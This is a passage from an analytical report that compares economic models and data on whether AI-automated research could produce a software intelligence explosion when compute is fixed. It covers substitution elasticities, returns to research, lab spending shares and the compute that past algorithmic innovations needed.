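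The initial speed-up accounts for most of the one-year results. Three years of overall progress from algorithms alone requires six years' worth of algorithmic progress, so a constant sixfold speed-up would achieve it in one year. Under the distribution Davidson and Houlden chose, there is a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least sixfold. Ten years of overall progress would require a twentyfold speed-up, and the chance of one at least that large is 17%. Both probabilities are within three percentage points of the simulated results, so the simulations that accelerate and those that slow down must roughly cancel out. Feedback matters more over four months. A constant 32-fold speed-up, the highest allowed, would produce only about five years of overall progress in that time, but 12% of the simulations reached ten.

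A shortage of experimental compute would therefore reduce the initial speed-up in this forecast. Davidson and Houlden considered several estimates of that speed-up. Five researchers from leading AI companies were asked how much a workforce like this would speed up AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of 5, or about 10 for algorithms alone. When the interviewer asked about each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers multiplied to 28 for algorithms. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives 15, the product of 5.5 from faster thinking and 2.8 from the additional copies. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found the easy improvements. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, 900 times the labor would speed up research 4.8 times, before any allowance for duplicated work.

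Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r also depends on chips. They start at 1.4, based on Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because a lab can use a more efficient method to train a smarter model, which is worth more than additional copies of the old one. They then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They lower it to 3 because experimental compute was growing along with the number of researchers and would now stop growing, and to 1.7 because each new scale of hardware let researchers pick up algorithms that only work at that scale. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse as algorithms approach their limit.

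Davidson and Houlden's cut in r from 4 to 3 looks too small under their own formula. If experimental compute had been growing as fast as research staff and had a weight of 1/2, half of past progress would be due to compute, and r should fall to 2. With the remaining adjustments in the same proportions, r would end up at about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that near-frontier experiments matter most and that labs have not been able to run more of them over time. That may be true, but skeptics give the same argument as their main reason for expecting a bottleneck.

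Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that setting σ to 1 is an important assumption, and a fairly small change to it can push r below the threshold. Suppose labor and compute have equal weight today. By the time there is 900 times as much labor, its weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.42 if ρ is −0.05, and to 0.20 if ρ is −0.2. An r of 1.2 falls to 1.0 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. Davidson's preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, therefore includes values at which progress would start slowing down as soon as AI took over the research, though it would still be faster than today for a while. Experiments that needed less compute could keep progress accelerating, but the simulations hold the experimental input constant and so don't include this effect.

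The distance to the limit is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 computations, and they assume that training the first AI that can fully automate research will take 10^28. AI could therefore improve by about four powers of ten, give or take two, before it learns as efficiently as a person. They add another four to ten powers of ten for better data and for learning methods that the brain can't use. Historical evidence for gains on that scale is lacking. The largest gain they found in Epoch AI's data was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of matching GPT-2. They also concede that returns might worsen much sooner, perhaps because large gains "require massive computational experiments that are not available." Even with their middle values, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance, or a little under two years'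 worth of progress.

### Waiting for the next model

Even if an AI company could run all the experiments it wanted, it might still have to wait for its next generation of AI researchers to finish training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this wait as a separate obstacle. More efficient algorithms can shorten it, since a training run that needs half as many computations takes half as long on the same chips. But a lab that uses an efficiency improvement to shorten training can't also use it to make the model smarter.

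Davidson and Houlden simulated this trade-off. In a typical accelerating case, algorithmic efficiency doubles about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the lab uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. Retraining hardly changed how often three years of progress fit into one year, which happened in 57% of simulations with retraining and 56% without it.

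*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also reports spreadsheet simulations in which the delay is much longer. If the initial training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other values are extreme. If the initial run lasts 30 days, it takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. The spreadsheet starts with long training runs, whereas the more optimistic calculation assumes that labs have already been shortening their runs as progress sped up. In either case, retraining appears to delay the explosion by several months rather than slow progress permanently.

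Experiments take time for a similar reason. Many computations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that growth models omit this constraint. In these models, λ reduces the benefit of additional researchers, but every doubling of the workforce still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell compares this to expecting a robot factory to double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring enough of today's engineers.

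In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or growth settles at a higher steady rate instead, so an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion. Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and seeing when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. The test would also have to separate the effect of this duplication from the effect of the problem getting harder as the agents make progress.

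### Superhuman coders and research taste

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. The model behind it uses milestones instead of a growth equation. For each milestone, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long human researchers would need to reach the next one with a fixed supply of hardware, and by how much AI would speed them up.

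| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | |

The 19 years of human work between the second and third rows, for example, take about four months because the AI speedup rises from 25-fold at the beginning to 250-fold at the end. In the median forecast, going from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about a year with no increase in training compute, but the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

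This model accounts for experimental compute through its speed-up estimates, which rest on small surveys and guesses, rather than as a separate input. A superhuman coder writes code about 100 times as fast as a company's human staff, but Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it makes research only 5 times as fast, because the lab still has to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They reached that number by multiplying guesses about how a lab with unlimited coding labor would use its chips. Giving the most urgent project all the chips for a while might make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast, and catching bugs and stopping bad runs early might make it 1.2 to 2 times as fast.

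To estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with a poll of six AI safety researchers, who thought they would work at about 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking, so progress would be 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one, then reduced the estimate to 26 times as fast because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

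A cross-check gave 24, but it used the same five-person survey that Davidson and Houlden relied on. Respondents were asked to imagine that compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, so their answers do not apply to fixed compute. A third method, multiplying separate guesses as for the superhuman coder, gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high.

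Beyond this milestone, the forecast depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that without better taste, labs would soon run into sharply diminishing returns on their fixed hardware. They surveyed eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose median estimate was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the taste of its best researcher instead of its median one. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as one that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. Two such gaps multiply the pace by about 10, which raises the forecast speedup from 25 times to 250 times.

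No one has observed taste at that level. If taste beyond that of the best human added nothing to the pace, the speed-up would stay at 25, and the last two stretches, which total 114 years of human work, would take about four and a half years instead of six months. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the best researchers are so far ahead of typical ones that people are unlikely to be near the maximum. This is a fair reason to expect some room for improvement, but it gives little indication of how much of that room an AI could use when every lesson still requires chip time.

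Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast implies an r of about 4, well above Davidson's 1.2. They attribute the difference mainly to how each side counts new capabilities. Davidson starts from the decline in compute needed to match older systems and multiplies r by 2 to allow for smarter models. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this undercounts abilities that older methods might never have reached with any amount of compute.

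The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), does have experimental compute as an input. It treats coding labor and experimental compute as slight complements, with a ρ of about −0.16, and multiplies the result by research taste. Extra coding labor therefore helps less when the lab has less compute for experiments, while better taste raises the value of every experiment. Including experimental compute in the model pushed the predicted arrival of superhuman coders back by about a year, out of a total revision of five years.

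The new model also lets the compute supply grow, so its main forecasts don't apply to a freeze, but one of its other outputs nearly does. The AI Futures Project calculated whether improvements in taste alone, with no more compute or coding labor, would make each doubling of AI's speed-up of research come faster than the last. This happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the *AI 2027* model each took about 30% less time. The team attributes most of the change to a new estimate of how quickly AI systems gain taste, based on how fast they have passed through the human range on other skills.

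The calculation sets no limit on how good research taste can get, and such a limit would slow progress somewhat. It also doesn't account for labs changing their research to suit the chips they have. The AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of AI fully automating coding, compared with the model's 26%. One of his reasons is that labs with vast amounts of labor could move to research that needs less experimental compute.

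### Money, efficiency and capability

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI software research as part of a larger economy with two feedback loops: research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

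A compute freeze would weaken the economic loop, since AI developers could no longer use higher revenue to buy more chips. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Faster automation is a plausible remedy for a shortage of human labor, but a weaker one for a shortage of chips for training runs.

Tadepalli, an economist at the AI policy research organization GovAI, looked more closely at the labor side of the loop. In his model, AI must improve in both capability and efficiency, whereas other models treat enough copies of a weak AI researcher as equal to a strong one. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of a unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace. If only capability improves,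 AI takes on more tasks but has to do them all on the same chips.

Each kind of improvement has its own r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly log growth in efficiency, 0.92 (about 2.5-fold), by the yearly log growth in research staff, 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), and gets 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half of the time, a measure from the evaluator METR. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people, and he attributes slightly less than half of the trend to algorithms. The resulting r is 3.45. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both values were above 1 in 49% of draws. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and uncertainty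 about its growth rate affected the outcome more than all the other inputs combined.

Tadepalli, however, uses "compute" to mean only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. He says his model does not cover the conditions under which a shortage of experimental or training compute could prevent an explosion. This omission also affects his estimate of r, because he attributes past efficiency gains entirely to growth in staff. If experimental compute had grown as fast as staff and contributed equally to those gains, freezing experimental compute would remove half of the effect, and his estimate of r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.53. Halving r in every draw would leave only about 8% of draws above the efficiency threshold.

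| Model | Treatment of experimental compute | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Discussed separately as an obstacle | r of 1 to 4; an explosion is plausible |
| Davidson and Houlden | Constant, with σ = 1, so there is no ceiling | About 60% chance of three years' progress in one year, and about 20% of ten |
| Forethought's retraining note | Left to a separate note; adds training time | An explosion takes two to three times as long |
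| Trammell | Experiments have steps that extra chips can't shorten | r above 1 is no longer enough for an explosion |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | No separate input; lowers the speed-ups through surveys and guesses | Superhuman coder to superintelligence in about a year |
| AI Futures Project | Separate input, a slight complement to coding labor; taste multiplies the result | Better taste alone sustains acceleration in 38% of simulations |
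| Davidson and colleagues | No freeze; higher output pays for more research | Singularity within six years |
| Tadepalli | Left out | Explosion in 49% of draws |

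## Estimates from AI companies' spending and staffing

Most of these simulations need a value for σ or r, and their builders based it on older fields of software, small surveys or their own judgment. AI companies' budgets offer more direct evidence. Chip prices and researchers' pay have changed, and the companies' response indicates how well one input can replace the other. Economists can also compare the growth of both inputs with the growth in algorithmic efficiency that followed.

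### What labs did when computation got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu gathered yearly data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Their main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assume that a company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. The CES formula then implies

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

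where K is experimental compute, L is the number of staff, w is the cost of an employee and p is the price of a unit of computation. σ is the slope of the line that relates compute per employee to the relative price of labor.

Suppose labor becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute. If σ is 0.5, a lab uses 3.2 times as much compute per employee, and compute's share of the budget falls because this increase is smaller than the drop in compute's relative price. If σ is 1, compute per employee rises tenfold and the shares stay the same. If σ is 2, it rises a hundredfold and compute takes up most of the budget. Each company has its own constant in the regression, so the slope is estimated from changes within companies over time.

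Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to labor would be associated with about 380 times as much compute per employee. The larger of their two standard errors (0.66), which allows for mistakes in the underlying data, gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.9. At every value in that interval, labor can eventually replace compute.

### One added variable

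The near-frontier version of their model gives the opposite result. It counts experiments relative to the size of the largest training runs, so Whitfill and Wu add training compute to the regression. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the top of the 95% interval, about 0.72, would limit research to about six times today's pace if compute and labor have equal weight.

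The same history can support both answers. In a hypothetical case, the price of compute falls by 90% over some years while pay stays the same. Over the same period, a lab's experimental compute and largest training run each grow 100-fold, and its staff grows fivefold.

- In raw compute, labor has become ten times as expensive relative to compute, and the lab uses 20 times as much compute per employee. That gives a σ of 1.3.
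- In near-frontier experiments, each experiment takes 100 times the computation at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The lab runs the same number as before with five times the staff. That gives a σ of 0.7.

Compute's share of the budget rises in both cases, but the rise is a sign that compute and labor can easily replace each other in the first case and that compute is a bottleneck in the second.

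Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ fell when they added training compute to the regression. They count this in favor of the near-frontier version, arguing that the estimate should not have changed if raw compute were the right measure. The drop is poor evidence against the raw-compute version, because they had no yearly figures for experimental compute and used a third of each company's training compute instead. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation. When a lab trains an unusually large model, its measured experimental compute rises by the same proportion, and the regression attributes most of that rise to training compute, leaving little to attribute to prices. The estimate would have fallen even if the raw-compute version were correct.

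The same shortcut causes a more basic problem for the near-frontier version. If experimental compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. The regression is meant to measure how labs trade off experiments against staff, but only the number of staff varies in these data.

### How fragile the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. The numbers in brackets are standard errors.

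| Version | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices adjusted | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

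The estimates in the near-frontier column barely change, which is unsurprising given how the data were built. Those in the raw-compute column are less stable, and the margin of error for the period from 2020 onward, when the companies most resembled today's, includes 1.

Adjusting the price of compute for better algorithms matters more. If better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, the true price of compute has fallen faster than the rental price. Labs then look less responsive to price, and σ falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but their main estimate is above 1, and a σ below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of research. With a weight of 2/3 on compute, the ceiling is about 30 times today's pace, close to Davidson's intuitive guess. σ also matters less if the same chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve,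 as Davidson's argument about experiments needing less compute implies.

There are several weak points in the data:

- **Staff.** The headcounts include everyone at the company. This does no harm if researchers stayed a constant share of staff. If sales and product teams grew faster, compute per researcher rose more than the data show, and the raw-compute σ is too low.
- **Pay.** Company accounts cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu relied on job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary is 40% of total pay. If stock has become a larger part of pay, labor costs have risen faster than the data show, and σ is too high.
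- **Cause and effect.** Researchers who learn to make good use of more compute become more valuable, which raises their pay. Pay and compute per employee would then rise together even if labs weren't replacing one with the other.

Whitfill and Wu tried to deal with the last problem by using only the part of the change in relative prices that local wages for skilled workers predict. Local wages are a strong predictor in the raw-compute version but a borderline one in the near-frontier version. Using them also doesn't remove the effect of time. Compute got much cheaper over the decade while labs used much more of it per employee, and anything else that pushed labs toward bigger models in those years, such as increased investment, would produce the same slope.

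The assumption about experimental compute comes from press reports that OpenAI spent a third as much on "research" compute as on "training" compute in 2024. Epoch AI chose not to use this split because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated the two categories. If final runs took about a tenth of R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimated, the rest of R&D used about nine times as much compute as the final runs, rather than a third as much.

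An error of this size would do no harm if it were the same every year, since it would only change the constant in the regression. Whitfill and Wu therefore need the ratio of other R&D compute to final-run compute to stay steady within each company, but no company has published that ratio over time. Denain and Wu's figures imply that it was about seven at Z.ai and 3.4 at MiniMax. It can probably also change quickly within a company, as it seems to have done at OpenAI between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

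Neither headline number deserves much weight. The raw-compute estimate crosses the critical value of 1 after one reasonable correction, and the near-frontier estimate depends heavily on an assumption about the input being studied. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

### Returns to research from a lab's budget

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers, as earlier studies had often done. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the ranges were very wide.

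The researchers don't trust these results. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, which owe a great deal to work on computer vision. To measure output, researchers have only an average growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, so they have to assume steady progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Jones built his growth equation for an economy in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but a software intelligence explosion would multiply them by powers of ten.

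Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's spending and staff after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate, the returns to research equal its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort:

returns = g_A / (α × g_K + (1 − α) × g_L)

They used these values, where a growth rate of 1.1 means multiplying by e^1.1, or 3.0, every year:

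| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, g_A | 1.1 (3.0-fold a year) | Studies of language model training |
| Growth in compute, g_K | 1.3 (3.7-fold) | OpenAI's yearly compute spending |
| Growth in labor, g_L | 0.85 (2.3-fold) | OpenAI's staff numbers |
| Weight on compute, α | 0.67 | Compute's share of research spending |

Research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives returns of 0.96, slightly below 1, for a period when labs' compute and staff were both growing. If compute is fixed and σ equals 1, only the labor term, which has a weight of about a third, keeps growing, so Ho and Whitfill divide the returns by three. This gives 0.32, and the same division brings their paper-based estimates below 1 as well.

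This 0.32 is the same quantity as r in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, where the middle value was 1.2. Part of the gap arises because Davidson and Houlden almost tripled their starting estimate to allow for smarter models and post-training. The same increase would raise Ho and Whitfill's figure to about 0.9. With a compute share of 0.59, the lowest they considered plausible, it would reach 1.15. The estimate is therefore close to the threshold with all of Davidson and Houlden's upward adjustments and far below it without them.

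The estimate of algorithmic progress matters just as much. Ho and Whitfill's formula gives these values of r for different yearly gains in efficiency, without Davidson and Houlden's adjustments:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute share 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 3-fold | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 10-fold | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 60-fold | 1.50 | 1.19 | 0.86 |

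At a compute share of two thirds, efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year for r to exceed 1. Ho's current best guess of tenfold is too low, though 30-fold is within both his 80% interval and MIRI's range.

The estimate omits two factors that would change it in opposite directions. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the growth of research effort and raise the estimated returns. The figure for compute growth is based on spending, so it omits the yearly increase in how much computation a dollar buys. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much each year, r falls from 0.32 to 0.27. More recent spending growth gives a similar r of 0.36, based on the threefold rise that Epoch AI reports for OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

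### Why spending shares matter, and where they stop being useful

Ho and Whitfill divide by three because compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. That share (67%) is the average of two estimates. The lower one, 59%, comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. The higher one, about 75%, leaves out staff who don't do research, adds stock pay and uses a broader definition of R&D compute.

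Newer accounts support a share in this range. According to a spending breakdown from Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Compute's share was 75% at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. Excluding final training runs, at the rates Denain and Wu estimated, lowers the share to about 70% at both. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs apart from inference, so its compute share was at least 59%.

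If a company minimizes costs, an input's share of its research budget can be used as an estimate of that input's elasticity. For example, a lab might spend $2 million on experimental compute and $1 million on researchers. If another dollar achieved more when spent on researchers, the lab would move money from compute to researchers until a dollar achieved the same either way. At that point, 1% more compute costs $20,000 and 1% more labor costs $10,000, so the extra compute must add twice as much research. If 1% more of both gives 1% more research, compute contributes two thirds of that increase and labor one third, which match their budget shares. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result for any number of inputs.

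Real labs may not have reached that point. Good researchers are hard to find at any salary, and training them and fitting them into teams takes time. Labs also buy chips for reasons other than research, such as serving customers. Labor could then be worth more at the margin than its third of the budget suggests, which would raise r. Cunningham and colleagues note that spending shares still show what a company believes each input is worth, even when the company has the balance wrong.

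The bigger limitation is that the shares describe only small changes from today's mix. If compute has two thirds of the budget, 1% more labor speeds up research by about a third of 1%, whatever σ is. A hundredfold increase in labor gives very different results:

| σ | Where the value comes from | Pace of research with 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Close to Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate | 1.05 times |
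| 0.7 | The manufacturing estimate used by Epoch AI | 2.2 times |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute with adjusted prices | 3.6 times |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | 4.6 times |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 20 times |

A lab's accounts for a single year fit all five rows equally well. Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 depends on the Cobb-Douglas row, the only one in which labor's weight stays at a third as labor becomes abundant. They think further analysis of existing data would add little and recommend experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

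### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the problem of extrapolation by asking only how strong the feedback loop is now. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips, is that three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

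They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, a 1% increase in training compute is associated with a score about 0.065 points higher, so tripling compute adds about seven points. They assume that a given percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount as an equal percentage gain in compute, which makes the last elasticity 6.5.

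The remaining elasticity has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive. Efficiency then eventually rises by about 15%, enough to add roughly another point to the next model's score. If the productivity gain is smaller, each round adds less than the one before.

To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

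Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and changing a single assumption can move either number a long way:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Their main calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithms raise capability half as much as compute does | 31% | 9% |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
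| Labor has a weight of one third in research | 15% | 3% |

The second row would reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list the tenfold estimate among their sources but use threefold, partly because their growth rates for research inputs come from about the same period. The growth of total research effort is also uncertain, and may now be much faster than threefold because OpenAI is rapidly increasing its inference compute for internal coding. Faster growth in effort would lower the returns to research and raise the threshold.

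The last row is the most relevant to a compute bottleneck. Staff were estimating how much faster they got through their own work, and experiments still needed chips. If compute is fixed and labor has a weight of one third, quadrupling labor productivity multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or 3% per point, which would be below even the lower threshold of 7%. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on research as a whole is smaller than the effect on people's tasks, and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

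However, averaging over 16 points may hide a recent rise in the rate. If the first eight points made staff only 1.3 times as productive and the last eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to strengthen as models improve, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The comparison is also mismatched, because the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview while the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8. If the models that produced the fourfold gain were only ten points apart, the rate would again be 15%.

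Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the same elasticity, without asking staff. The estimate is the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a smarter model relative to more copies of the old one. Older studies imply that one point on the index is worth roughly 15–30% more copies. Labs would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold at the upper figure, and couldn't reach it at the lower one. No lab publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

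Their assumption that algorithms and compute raise capability equally is also doubtful, because Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that some important methods help more in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until they outgrow the available training compute. Further improvements then have no effect until someone adds chips, so a compute freeze would stop progress even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they needed. But labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute were fixed for years, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

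## How much compute past algorithmic innovations needed

Published papers are a more direct source than company budgets for how much compute a new idea takes, because papers describe the experiments behind individual methods, while budgets cover research as a whole.

### The experiments behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Meta and DeepSeek both published detailed accounts of how they trained these models. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used for every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the estimates.

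He measured compute in two ways. Total operations is the number of calculations in all the experiments together. Hardware capacity is the number of calculations per second that the researchers' chips could perform. Three of his entries illustrate the difference:

| Innovation | Purpose | Total operations | Capacity, in trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Processes all the tokens of a text at once | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
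| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a step in the Transformer without changing its result | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads the memory load of training across many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

Eight Nvidia H100 chips, running at full theoretical speed, could repeat all the Transformer experiments in about an hour and a half and the FlashAttention experiments in about a day. A lab with slower chips could run the same experiments over a longer period. That wouldn't work for a method like ZeRO, because it is designed to make many chips work together. Testing it takes only a few training steps, but they have to run on many chips at once.

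Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. For the other 27, total operations per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the experiments in these papers got smaller relative to the largest training runs. This is some evidence against the assumption in one of Whitfill and Wu's models that only near-frontier experiments count.

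### Half of the innovations under a cap

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. Capping either total operations at GPT-2's training compute or hardware at eight H100s would have allowed about half of them. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Sorting his list by date makes this conclusion less secure. The table uses a cap of 10^21 operations, a little below GPT-2's training compute.

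| Period | Innovations | Within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 10 | 7 |
| 2020–2021 | 5 | 5 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 6 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Of the eight innovations from 2024, the one that needed the least compute took 2.76 × 10^21 operations, and most took around 10^23, so a cap at GPT-2's level would have ruled out all of them. The figure for hardware is also too high, because Barnett could find the hardware capacity for only 23 innovations. Of the 13 others, nine took more than 6 × 10^22 operations, which would take eight H100s over three months even at full theoretical speed.

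The rising totals may partly reflect how much compute researchers had available. Most of the 2024 methods came from companies with large clusters and little reason to limit their use of compute. If the trend reflects a real need, a compute freeze would become more restrictive every year. If the compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, a lab with the same chips could run only a sixteenth as many such projects after three years. Barnett extended the trend to 2028 and got a median of 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

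### Compute missing from the papers

Barnett's totals leave out some of the compute that innovations needed. Papers mostly report experiments that worked, so the totals omit many failed attempts. They also omit the earlier research a method builds on and most of the later tests that confirm it at scale.

Later tests of an innovation can use far more compute than the original experiments. One example is Muon, an optimizer that is not on Barnett's list. The Moonlight run that tested it at scale took about 10^23 operations, or 100 times the cap in the table, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

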